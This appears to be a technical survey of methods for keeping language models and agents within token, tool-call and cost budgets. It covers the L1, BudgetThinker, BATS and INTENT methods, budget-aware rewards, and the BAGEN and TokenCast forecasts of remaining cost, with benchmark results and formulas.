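On the 2024 AIME, L1-Max scored 16.3% with 1,024 tokens and 27.3% in its main setting. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, it scored 46.2% with about 720 tokens and 48.5% with about 870. GPT-4o, a far larger model that doesn't reason at length, scored 45.6% with 840 tokens. L1 also scored 20 to 25 points higher than budget forcing on the same starting model at 512 and 1,024 tokens. Budget forcing often cut the reasoning off midway, while L1 had learned to fit its reasoning within the token limit.

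The exact version's average length on mathematics was within about 3% of the target, but answers that were too long and too short cancel out in that average. A single answer typically missed the target by about 18%, or 370 tokens on a request for 2,000. Another 500 training steps reduced this error to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy at the larger budgets. On subjects outside the training data, average lengths were off by 21% for general reasoning and 41% for general knowledge.

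This is good evidence of a learned sense of length, because nothing in L1's context showed how much it had written. L1 could be keeping rough track as it writes, or it could be using the number in the prompt to choose a way of working that usually produces about that length. It did change how it worked, since its 4,096-token answers used words associated with self-correction and checking about twice as often as its 512-token ones. The larger errors on other subjects fit the second explanation, though some of those questions may not have given the model enough to write about. Measurements of the model's internal state could help distinguish the two explanations.

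The Korean company NAVER used both L1 rewards to train the model described in *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), with five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. A related method, *SelfBudgeter* (2025), trains the model to predict a budget for each question and then keep to it. The user no longer has to guess a suitable number, but the model can set a poor budget if it misjudges the question.

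### Markers during the reasoning

L1 gets its token budget once, at the start. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reminds the model of its budget while it reasons. A program divides the budget into eight equal parts and inserts a special marker at each boundary, showing what fraction remains. The model has to learn what the markers mean, but it doesn't have to count tokens itself.

The markers in the training data are accurate because Wen and colleagues started with finished answers, whose lengths they knew. They rounded each length up to the next multiple of 50 and used the result as the budget. For example, an answer of 1,930 tokens gets a budget of 1,950, with a marker about every 240 tokens. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples taught the model how answers develop between markers.

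One drawback is that every budget in these examples is less than 50 tokens above the answer's true length, so the budget and the answer have almost the same number of tokens left. When the marker for the last eighth of the budget appears, the answer is therefore reliably close to finished too. On a new problem, the budget may be nearly gone while much of the answer is still unwritten.

Wen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with 70% of the reward for a correct answer, 15% for the right format and 15% for length. The length part falls to zero when an answer exceeds its budget by a quarter. An answer that uses only three quarters of its budget loses about 6% of it. Training began with budgets of 6,000 tokens, moved down to 2,000, and ended with a mixture. The 1.5-billion-parameter version got these results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

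| Budget | Accuracy | Answers finished within budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| 4,000 | 84.8% | 95.4% |
| 6,000 | 85.8% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 87.4% | 97.2% |

The program forced a final answer when the model exceeded its budget, so the accuracy figures partly reflect that intervention. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the model scored 16.3% with 2,000 tokens, while the model it started from scored 14.8%. With 10,000 tokens, both scored 28.9%. The markers improved the model's control over length much more than its reasoning on hard problems.

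Markers at each eighth of the budget worked better than markers every 250 tokens, and markers every 50 tokens worked worst. The closest spacing may have done worst because the model had to learn 200 new markers for a budget of 10,000 tokens, rather than because frequent updates distract a model. A usage line in ordinary numbers would need no new markers.

BudgetThinker shows a model following a reading of its token budget that a program keeps accurate. ByteDance's Seed-OSS, an open model with 36 billion parameters released on August 20, 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025), produces the reading itself, according to vLLM's guide to running it, *Seed OSS 36B Instruct*. ByteDance Seed's model page, *Seed OSS 36B Base woSyn*, includes a sample with a budget of 512 tokens. During its reasoning the model writes, "I have used 258 tokens, and there are 254 tokens remaining for use." Later it reports 393 used and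 119 remaining, then writes that it has run out and will answer.

A program can add these lines to training data accurately because it works on finished text. It counts the tokens up to a given point, subtracts that count from the budget, and inserts a sentence stating how many tokens have been used and how many remain. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to predict those figures from the text before them. ByteDance probably did something like this, since a person could hardly count the tokens by hand.

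When the model is in use, however, no program corrects the count. The task is made easier because each new line can build on the last one. To get from 258 to 393, the model only has to judge that it has written about 135 tokens since. SiliconFlow, a company that hosts the model, shows an earlier line in what seems to be the same example, with 129 tokens used, so the gaps are 129, 129 and 135. A model could produce figures like these by writing a line at regular intervals and adding about 130 each time. A steady error of 3% would build up to almost 500 tokens by the end of a 16,384-token budget.

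ByteDance recommends budgets in multiples of 512, which it used in training. If the budget is 0, the model should answer directly. A sample response in vLLM's *Seed OSS 36B* begins with a statement that the budget is 0, followed by the answer.

Seed-OSS comes closest to writing out a learned estimate of its reasoning length, but a few samples can't show how accurate its counts are. The s1 model also wrote a countdown, but it kept generating after the countdown reached zero. A developer should compare the model's stated counts with the real token counts at several budgets, and separately check whether the model stops when, by its own count, the budget is used up.

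### When a training limit becomes a habit

A model can also pick up a limit that no prompt mentions. Developers usually cap the length of each attempt during reinforcement learning to save money, and an attempt that reaches the cap without an answer scores zero. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics in this way with a cap of about 8,000 tokens, then tested it on AIME problems with larger and smaller budgets:

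| Budget in the test | Original model | After training with an 8,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

Training raised scores at the cap by 41 points, but the model stopped benefiting from extra room. Even with 64,000 tokens available, models trained with this cap used about 6,200 on average, compared with 27,300 for the original. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this *budget internalization* and found it in three families of small models. A developer who tests only at the training cap would miss a 22-point loss at larger budgets.

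Training seems to have compressed the model's reasoning, not just taught it to stop early. In a version with a 4,000-token cap, adding "Wait" up to four times made the model write about 2,600 more tokens per AIME problem but didn't change its score at the largest budget.

The main cause of the accuracy loss at the largest budget appears to be training on reasoning that a limit has cut short. The original model failed to finish 79% of the training problems within 8,000 tokens. Training on easier problems, of which it failed to finish 24%, reduced the loss to 7 points but also reduced the gain at the cap from 41 points to 12. Supervised fine-tuning gave a cleaner comparison. Training on examples that a program had cut off at 4,000 tokens and completed with a forced answer lowered accuracy at the largest budget by 38 points. Examples that ended naturally within 4,000 tokens didn't cause this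 loss, but they didn't help at the lower budgets either.

On GPQA, the model trained with the 8,000-token cap cut its average output from 11,150 tokens to 4,560 and lost only 2 points. On a coding benchmark, it cut its output from 38,320 tokens to 8,310 and lost 1 point. For an agent that makes many such calls, using fewer tokens could be worth the slightly lower scores.

The model learns a sense of length without being given a number. Zavidnyi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether it represents the cap or has simply become used to shorter reasoning. Even when every training prompt mentioned the cap, the habit carried over to prompts that didn't. A model trained with a stated budget of 4,000 tokens still averaged 5,600 when the test prompts left the budget out. When they included it, the average dropped to 2,500 tokens, well below the budget, and accuracy fell from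 52% to 38%.

None of the methods tested kept both the full gain at the cap and the original model's performance when given a larger token budget. One suggested solution is to train with several caps and tell the model which one applies. L1 varied the stated length in a similar way, but only up to 4,000 tokens. The experiments used small models and mostly mathematics problems, so the effect may be weaker in the largest models.

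### Effort settings in current products

Several leading products let developers choose a level of effort instead of a number of tokens. OpenAI's API already had low, medium and high settings in early 2025. Zavidnyi and colleagues note that recent models from Qwen and DeepSeek also have effort settings. Anthropic has a similar setting, and calls its newer models' control over their own reasoning *adaptive thinking*.

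A fixed token budget that suits one kind of task can be wasteful or far too small for another. With the same settings, the original Qwen3.5-4B averaged about 11,000 tokens on science questions, 27,000 on AIME problems and 38,000 on coding. L1-Max, which could stop early, often matched or beat the exact-length version with as little as half the tokens.

The disadvantage of effort levels is that they don't guarantee a particular length of reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that OpenAI's documentation said only that lower effort "can" reduce the tokens used for reasoning. They suspected that the setting might just change the prompt, so they tried prompting their own model to think either briefly or for a long time. On AIME problems, the model used 8,033 tokens when told to think briefly and 9,651 when told to think for a long time. With neither instruction, it used only 6,109 and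 was more accurate. Commercial settings may work much better than this, because companies can train their models to respond to each level.

An effort setting is a general instruction about thoroughness, which a model can follow without tracking how many tokens it has used. Developers who need a token count have to measure it at each effort level on a sample of their own tasks, as for a task budget, and can then choose the lowest level that is accurate enough. The response cap should then be well above the longest reasoning in the sample, with room for the answer, because cutting off the reasoning saves tokens but loses the result.

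## Dividing a budget over many steps and tool calls

Unlike a model that reasons to a single answer, an agent uses tokens on tool results as well as on its own writing, and it can't tell how long a result will be until after it makes the call. In the search agents tested in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one web page could add up to 150,000 characters, or tens of thousands of tokens. If the page is useless, the agent has to use more tokens to read another.

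An agent can't get back what it has spent, so a poor early choice limits what it can do later. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian et al., 2026) describes an agent that researches company shares with a fixed amount of money for each company. Web search is nearly free but unreliable. Official filings cost more, and the database is sensitive to how queries are worded. A premium data service is accurate but can take most of the budget in one call. The agent can run short by buying the premium data straight away or by repeating the cheap search too often, even though each call seems reasonable at the time.

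### An example with ten searches

Suppose an agent has to identify a person from a few clues and has ten searches left. It can search a newspaper archive, which has a 50% chance of containing the person but takes six searches to work through and gives no answer until the end. It can also check five other candidates, each with an 8% chance of being the right person, using one search to confirm or rule out each. In the remaining 10% of cases, the agent won't find the person either way.

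With ten searches, the agent can work through the archive and check four candidates, for an 82% chance of success. Checking all five candidates and skipping the archive gives a 40% chance. The order also matters, because if the agent checks all five first and they all fail, it has five searches left, one too few for the archive.

With only three searches from the start, the archive is out of reach. The best plan is to check three candidates, which gives 24%.

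But an agent with three of its ten searches left may already be partway through the archive. Suppose it has used four searches on the archive and three on candidates it ruled out. The archive's chance has risen to 50/76, or 66%. Finishing the archive takes two more searches, which leaves one to check another candidate.

| Situation | Best plan that includes the archive | Candidates only |
|---|---|---|
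| 10 searches left, nothing started | 82% | 40% |
| 3 searches left, nothing started | Not possible | 24% |
| 3 searches left, archive needs 2 more | 76% | 21% |

The agent should therefore make opposite choices at the same count of three, depending on how much work the archive still needs. A countdown gives the agent only this count, so it has to estimate how much work remains. *BAGEN* (2026) tests this ability by asking agents partway through a task how many more tokens they will need.

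### Why more tool calls may not help

Liu, Wang and colleagues gave their agents two tools, one for searching the web and one for opening pages, with a separate limit on each. They first tested a plain agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and had to answer BrowseComp questions, which require persistent searching. The agent averaged 13.8 searches with a limit of 30 calls per tool and 14.2 with a limit of 100. It usually stopped because it thought it had a good enough answer or was stuck, and its context didn't show that most of its calls were unused.

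Their Budget Tracker adds two pieces of text. The opening prompt gives the agent advice for four levels of remaining budget:

| Share of budget left | Searches per step | Pages per step | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5 varied queries | Up to 2–3 | Explore broadly |
| 30–70% | 2–3 refined queries | 1–2 | Fill the main gaps |
| 10–30% | 1 focused query | At most 1 | Check one critical fact or finish |
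| Under 10% | 1, only if essential | 1, only if essential | Answer, or admit that there is no answer |

After each tool result, the harness also adds the number of calls used and remaining for each tool. This needs no training.

With a limit of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 14.6%. Across three models and three sets of search questions, the gains ranged from 1.0 to 2.6 points, and some were within the variation between runs. The larger benefit was lower cost. With only 10 calls per tool, the agent with the tracker scored 12.8% at 6.8 cents per question, while the plain agent needed the 100-call limit and 9.9 cents to reach 12.6%. At the 10-call limit, the agent ran only slightly more searches with the tracker than without it, but opened nearly twice as many pages.

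The effect was much larger on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With a limit of 50 tool calls, Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.8% of them without the tracker and 55.4% with it. It averaged about 46 calls in both cases, close to the limit, so the tracker probably helped it finish a fix before the harness stopped it. The search agent without the tracker, by contrast, tended to stop before using all its calls.

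These experiments don't separate the effect of the count from the effect of the advice. An agent might search better just because its prompt recommends several varied queries at the start, so a developer who adds only the count shouldn't expect the same gains.

### Planning and checking with the budget in view

The full method, BATS, builds on the tracker. The agent first sorts the clues in a question into broad ones, such as a profession, that can produce candidates, and narrow ones that can confirm a candidate. It then keeps a branching checklist that records whether each step is pending, done, failed or partly done, and the calls that step used. Failed steps stay on the list so that the agent doesn't repeat them.

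When the agent proposes an answer, the model checks it against each clue and chooses one of three actions based on the result and the remaining budget:

- If every clue fits, it accepts the answer, and then uses any remaining calls for a new attempt.
- If a few clues are still unverified but the approach looks sound and there is enough budget, it continues.
- If it finds a contradiction, or has too little budget to fix the current approach, it switches to another one.

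In the last two cases, it also writes a summary of what it found and why the attempt fell short, and this summary can replace the full history. When either tool reaches its limit, a model picks the best accepted answer.

Using Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 100 calls per tool, BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp, compared with 12.6% for the plain agent. On a Chinese version of the benchmark, BATS scored 46.0% and the plain agent 31.5%. Much of the gain came from continuing after the first accepted answer. A version that stopped there scored 18.7% on BrowseComp, and removing the checking step from that version lowered its score to 15.4%.

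BATS roughly doubled the plain agent's accuracy on BrowseComp, but at eleven times the cost, averaging 87 searches and about $1.10 per question. On the Chinese benchmark, the version of BATS that stops early was cheaper than running the plain agent many times and taking the most common answer. It scored over 37% for about 23 cents per question, while the repeated runs cost more than 50 cents per question for a similar score.

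### Letting a formula choose the next step

BATS leaves it to the model to interpret the remaining budget. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, instead use a formula to decide which line of inquiry the agent should pursue next. After each tool result, the model scores how much progress the last step made. They ask about progress because models tend to overrate their position when asked how good it is overall. The program then picks a line at random, giving each one a weight of

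$$w = V^{1/r},$$

where $V$ is the line's accumulated score and $r$ is the share of the budget left. If tokens and tool calls both have limits, $r$ is the smaller of the two shares.

Suppose the archive in the example scores 0.6 and each of the five candidates scores 0.4. With all ten searches left, the exponent is 1 and the program picks the archive 23% of the time. With three left, the exponent is 3.3 and the program picks it 44% of the time, rising to 92% with one left. The agent explores more when many searches remain and increasingly picks the highest-scoring option as they run out.

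This works only if the scores reflect how far each line is from an answer. An agent with three searches left can't get an answer from an archive that needs six more, but the formula will favour that archive unless the model has lowered its score.

On four sets of questions that require combining several facts, the method gave exactly correct answers 33.8% of the time, using the open model GPT-OSS-20B and a budget of five tool calls. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs scored 33.4%, but used twenty calls and four times as many tokens. In a test with ten calls, removing the budget from the method's formula lowered the score from 38.8% to 30.9%.

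### Deciding whether to check first

Agents also have to decide whether to check something or act on their best guess. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) starts with a puzzle in which one of several boxes holds a prize. The agent can check a box before choosing, but each check multiplies the final reward by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. With two boxes, one check reveals where the prize is, so checking is worth $\gamma$ and guessing is worth $p$, the probability that the likelier box holds the prize. The agent should guess if $p > \gamma$. If $p$ is 70%, the agent should check when a check preserves 80% of the reward and guess when it preserves only 60%.

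Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed the best strategy in 94% of three-box puzzles when the prompt gave the probabilities and the model could reason before acting. Without reasoning, it did so in 20%. The model can therefore calculate the best strategy when it is given the probabilities, but real tasks rarely provide them.

Calibrate-Then-Act estimates them separately and puts them in the prompt. For factual questions, the agent must choose whether to answer from memory or search. Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was, then used past results to correct the confidence it stated. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3, so the model's uncorrected confidence was a very poor guide to whether it needed to search. Reward rose modestly, from 0.283 to 0.293, although always searching gave a reward of only 0.213.

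In another task, the agent had to read a data file whose format it could only guess from the filename. It could test its guesses first or simply run its code, and the relative penalties for each varied. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but the agent always tested first, even when running the code carried the smaller penalty. With estimated probabilities in the prompt during training, the reward reached 0.268, and the agent tested more often when failed code carried a large penalty.

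### Allowing for retries

A plan that fits the budget on paper can still fail if the agent has to repeat some of its calls. INTENT, the method that Liu, Tian and colleagues propose, allows for this before each purchase:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. A second model simulates the rest of the agent's plan as if every call succeeded, which gives a list of the calls the agent expects to make.
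3. For each call, it estimates the chance $\rho$ of getting what the agent wants. A call with price $c$ then has an expected cost of $c/\rho$, because the agent will need $1/\rho$ attempts on average.
4. If the total exceeds the remaining budget, the program blocks the call and shows the agent the projected plan so that it can find a cheaper one.

Suppose the agent has 50 units left and its plan contains two calls. One uses 12 units and works 80% of the time, and the other uses 15 and works half the time. Making each call once would use 27 units, but retrying each until it works would use an average of 12/0.8 + 15/0.5 = 45, which just fits. A developer can scale this estimate up or down to make the agent more or less cautious.

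The tests used 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units and 20 tools at random prices between 5 and 50.

| Method | Solved, GPT-4.1 mini | Within budget | Solved, GPT-5 nano | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 19.1% | 34.5% | 18.1% | 24.7% |
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 30.9% | 67.2% | 48.5% | 87.6% |
| Simple search that drops plans over budget | 44.9% | 100% | 57.2% | 100% |
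| BATS | 53.0% | 100% | 52.8% | 100% |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% | 100% |

Much of the improvement over prompting came from blocking calls the agent couldn't afford. INTENT's forecasts added another 19 points on both models. INTENT used 1.7 times as many tokens as the unassisted agent with GPT-4.1 mini and 2.4 times as many with GPT-5 nano. BATS used 5.8 times as many with GPT-5 nano and still did worse than the simple search, so its success with web questions may not carry over to tools with different prices. The market is also artificial, because prices are random and an expensive tool is no better than a cheap one.

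### Training an agent to divide its budget

All these methods rely on instructions or extra software while the agent works. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained the agent itself in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They used Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters and trained separate versions for budgets in tokens, API calls and steps, each on six budget sizes. The prompt gave the total budget, and the harness reported how much was left after every step.

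When the agent had a token budget, the prompt also told it to decide how many tokens its next step would use, state that number in its first line and keep to it. The harness then reported how many tokens the step had used. The reward depended only on the final result and the total tokens used, not on whether the stated number was accurate.

Lamb and colleagues compared ten rewards that take the budget into account. The one they call Dual came closest to the best result on average:

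$$\text{reward} = R - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{C}{B} - 1,\ 0,\ 1\right) - \Lambda_B\,[C > B].$$

$R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $C$ is the amount spent and $B$ is the budget. $[C > B]$ is 1 if the agent overspent and 0 otherwise. The middle term grows with the size of the overspend. The last term penalizes any overspend by the same amount, $\Lambda_B$, which training adjusts separately for each budget size. $\Lambda_B$ starts at 0, rises while more than 5% of attempts at that budget overspend, and can't exceed 0.5.

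This is how Dual, at its highest penalty, compares with three simpler rewards:

| Attempt | Task success only | Gate | Gate-Neg | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success within budget | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Success, 20% over | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Success at twice the budget | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Failure within budget | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, 20% over | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.6 |

If the reward counts only task success, the agent isn't penalized for exceeding its budget. Gate-Neg penalizes overruns so heavily that an agent near its limit scores higher by giving up than by finishing slightly over. Dual avoids both problems by penalizing overruns without ever scoring a success below a failure within budget. Its separate penalties also prevent the agent from offsetting overruns on small budgets by staying well within large ones.

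Dual has another advantage early in training, when every attempt at a small budget may fail and overspend. Gate gives all of these attempts 0, so they provide no training signal. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, Dual's middle term subtracts 0.1 for an attempt that used 1,200 tokens and 0.4 for one that used 1,800, which favours the shorter attempt.

### Results on new budgets and tasks

Lamb and colleagues did most of the training in AppWorld, where agents write Python code to carry out tasks in simulated apps. They also used BabyAI, a text-based grid game. They compared the trained agents with the original models and with models trained on task success alone, all of which received the same budget information.

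With a budget of 36 steps in AppWorld, the original 9B model solved only 37% of tasks, and the 4B model 19%. With token budgets, the 9B model went over budget in more than half of its runs. Training on task success helped, but models trained with the better budget-based rewards solved more tasks within the limit and went over budget less.

These gains extended to budgets the agents had not trained on. The 9B model trained on step budgets from 10 to 29 and was tested on budgets from 4 to 36. The token-budget tests covered only new values between the training ones. The agents trained on step budgets also kept their advantage on harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps and on ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks.

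Besides changing when they stopped, three of the budget-trained agents made more API calls per step when they had fewer steps. They made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The agent trained only on task success made about one call per step regardless of the budget, although its prompt also advised it to combine calls.

On average, Dual's success rate within budget was 2.9 points below that of the best reward for each budget, compared with 3.3 for Gate and 6.0 for Gate-Neg. Stopping training attempts at the limit did worse than Gate, with an average gap of 7.6 points, perhaps because the agent never learned from what happened after it passed the limit. The difference between Dual and Gate is too small to show which is better, since most results come from a single training run, and when the team repeated one of the other methods, its scores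 varied by about 10 points at some budgets. Gate is much simpler, so it is a sensible place to start.

### Where agents still overspend or underspend

Training an agent without varying its budget can make it worse at working within a small one. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that the benefits of ordinary reinforcement learning shrank when they allowed fewer turns, and on some tasks the original model did better. When they compared the two models' next actions from the same starting points on a coding benchmark, the trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of cases, but in 67.3% of cases right after a mistake. The training had mainly taught it to recover from errors, which takes extra turns. Varying the turn limit during training improved results across budgets.

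Overspending often comes from repeatedly trying something that isn't working. Liu, Wang and colleagues also note that models often underestimate how much they have used. Even the budget-trained agents sometimes exceeded their limits.

Underspending is easier to miss because the run ends normally and costs less. When its prompt included prices and spending, GPT-5 nano stayed within budget in 87.6% of tasks but solved only 59% of the tasks it could have solved within budget. Liu, Tian and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. Gate-Neg generally produced the least overspending, but its agents also succeeded somewhat less often, possibly because they held back near the limit.

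Developers can look for both problems by running the same tasks at several budgets and recording how many the agent solves within the limit, how often it goes over and how much it leaves unused. If its usage barely changes from one budget to another, the agent may be ignoring the budget, or the tasks may not need more. Success rates can help distinguish these explanations, since an agent that fails hard tasks with most of its calls unused has probably stopped too soon. With API-call budgets, the number of calls the trained AppWorld agents made depended much more on task difficulty than on the stated budget.

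It is less clear whether training can replace planning software when prices change. Liu, Tian and colleagues argue that it can't, because an agent can't learn in advance about new tools or a service that has become unreliable. Lamb and colleagues trained agents that coped with new budget sizes and some unfamiliar apps, but each agent handled only one kind of resource, and every API call cost the same. An agent that has to choose between a cheap search and an expensive database still needs current prices in its context, and probably a program that blocks purchases that would exceed its budget.

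## Estimating what a task still needs, and stopping when it cannot be finished

A countdown shows an agent how much of its allowance is left, but the agent, or a program monitoring it, has to estimate how much more the task will need. *BAGEN* tests how well agents make this estimate partway through a task. It is one of the papers that call the amount still needed the "remaining budget".

### Forecasts before the run starts

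*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang et al., 2026) tested whether eight leading models could predict their own token use on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent could explore the code and run commands first, but it had to produce an estimate instead of a fix. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Input tokens were usually harder to predict than output tokens, and every model tended to underestimate both. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the task itself, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many on the prediction as on the task.

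These forecasts are hard partly because token use varies between runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues found that two runs could differ by a factor of 30, although the longest of four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest. Human judgement of difficulty is also a weak guide to token use. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a developer under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

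A trial run predicts a task's cost better than asking the model does. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the open model Kimi K3 on five coding tasks with various task descriptions and effort settings. A predictor fitted to four of the tasks missed the costs of the fifth by a median of 161%. Adding one 11-cent run of the fifth task reduced the error to 36%. Multiplying the forecast by 1.9 then covered the typical cost of 90% of the settings, though a single run could still exceed it. This method suits tasks that recur in slightly different forms, because the task has to be run once before its cost can be forecast.

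### Asking again at every turn

BAGEN's test works as follows:

1. An agent does a task without a budget, while a program records each turn, its cost and the final outcome.
2. For every turn except the last, the program shows the same model the recording up to that point, the usage so far and a total budget.
3. The model gives a lower and an upper bound on what the task still needs, or answers "impossible" if it thinks the agent can't finish within the budget.
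4. The program compares the answer with what happened in the rest of the recording.

Replaying a finished run keeps the tokens used for estimating separate from those used for the task. The estimates also can't influence the run, so the test measures a model's judgement but not whether an agent would use it well.

If the run succeeds and its true remaining cost is $R$, an interval from $L$ to $H$ scores

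$$S = [L \le R \le H] \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{H - L}{R}\right).$$

The first factor is 1 if the interval contains $R$ and 0 if it doesn't. The second rewards narrow intervals. Answering "impossible" on a run that succeeds scores 0. Suppose the example agent, with 70,000 tokens left after step 20, will need another 54,000:

| Estimate | Contains 54,000? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 to 65,000 | Yes | 1 − 20,000/54,000 = 0.63 |
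| 30,000 to 50,000 | No | 0 |
| 20,000 to 80,000 | Yes | 0, because the interval is wider than 54,000 |

The last estimate is correct but useless, since it doesn't show whether 70,000 tokens will be enough. The score treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although underestimates can do more harm. An agent that expects to need at most 50,000 tokens may take on extra work and run out, while one that expects to need 60,000 to 70,000 will only be a little too careful.

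*BAGEN* tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments: Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; Search-R1, a set of questions that need several searches; SWE-bench, a set of real software problems; and Warehouse, where the agent runs a simulated company with limits on time, storage and money. All five models ran with reasoning off or set low, so the results may understate what they could do, and newer models may estimate better.

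### Optimistic estimates and late alarms

The models that solved the most tasks did not always give the best estimates. On Search-R1, Opus 4.7 solved more tasks than Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% versus 71.1%), but its intervals contained the true value less often (23.1% of the time versus 36.5%). On SWE-bench, GPT-5.2's intervals were correct most often, at 44.3%, but it solved fewer tasks than three other models.

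BAGEN reports a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and how often the intervals were right. Elsewhere it reports the same figure between task success and the quality of the feasible-or-impossible verdicts, and between the quality of those verdicts and the intervals' accuracy. Warehouse has no task success rate, so correlations with success can use at most 15 of the 20 combinations of model and environment. The exact figure therefore deserves little weight, but a model's success rate seems to be a poor guide to how good its estimates are.

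In all 20 combinations, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, and the weaker models were generally more optimistic. On runs that ended in failure, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Seeing more of a run didn't always improve their judgments. Gemini's judgments on Sokoban were much better over the whole run than on the first turn, while Qwen's on SWE-bench were worse.

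Bai and colleagues similarly found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Runs that used more tokens also had more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

A drop in the model's stated confidence may not be enough reason to stop a run. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence estimates on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. A second copy of the model read the unfinished run and estimated its chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, against a true success rate of 27%. But confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that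 failed, so a harness that stopped runs whenever it dropped would have stopped both at similar rates.

### Forecasts from a separate program

Before using a model's estimate, a developer should compare it with simple arithmetic. BAGEN's baseline assumes that the agent will keep spending at its average rate so far. If it has spent $C_k$ after $k$ of $T$ turns, the forecast is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{C_k}{k}\,T - C_k.$$

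The example agent has used 120,000 new tokens in 20 steps. If the work takes 28 steps, the formula gives 48,000 for the remaining eight, which is close but leaves out the 6,000-token report. The formula also requires $T$, the total number of steps, which most agents don't have in advance. BAGEN compared the models with the formula only in Warehouse, where the number of turns is fixed. The models usually did better than the formula on storage, especially early in a run, but the formula often did about as well on money.

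*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) trains a small statistical model on records of past runs to forecast the total tokens the provider will process. That total includes resent history, so context growth matters. Suppose the example agent reads a 20,000-token file in step 21, with seven more steps and the report to come. The harness will resend that file in eight more requests, adding 160,000 tokens of input. To account for this, TokenCast predicts the number of future calls and the growth of the context separately, then combines the two predictions.

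With GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, TokenCast's predictions before the run were off by an average of 144,000 tokens, barely better than the agent's own, which were off by 152,000. During the run, TokenCast's average error fell to 80,000 tokens and the agent's to 126,000. TokenCast also gives intervals meant to contain the true remaining token use 90% of the time. In tests with repeated runs, they did so 91.2% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the agent's intervals, but they were about 60% wider. TokenCast's updates take little compute because they need no calls to a language model.

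Ouyang and colleagues replayed recorded runs and found that stopping rules based on these forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget, while letting the same share of runs reach their recorded end. They didn't measure how many of those runs had solved the task. TokenCast also needs data from the type of task it is forecasting. On an unfamiliar type, its mid-run forecasts had a 47% larger error than the agent's own forecasts, but after adapting to 20 tasks of that type, its error was 15% smaller than the agent's.

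### Training a model to estimate

*BAGEN* also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to estimate costs in an easier version of Sokoban. Supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy at judging whether a task was feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. Half of the test cases were impossible, so always answering "impossible" would have scored 50%. Before fine-tuning, the model scored lower than that, which suggests some of the gain came from learning the answer format.

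Intervals improved less. They contained the actual number of tokens needed 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with the midpoint typically off by 28%. Wider intervals are right more often. Fine-tuning the model to give a range of 1,000 tokens either side raised the figure to 90% or more, but the total budget was only 2,500 tokens, and the midpoint's typical error rose to about 170%.

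Results varied widely across the other environments. After separate training for each environment, intervals contained the true value 78.5% of the time for spending in Warehouse and 56.7% of the time in Search-R1. On SWE-bench, only about half of the trained model's answers were in a valid format, and none of its intervals contained the true value. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17–36% of their reward. BAGEN therefore offers little evidence that training on puzzles would help a coding agent.

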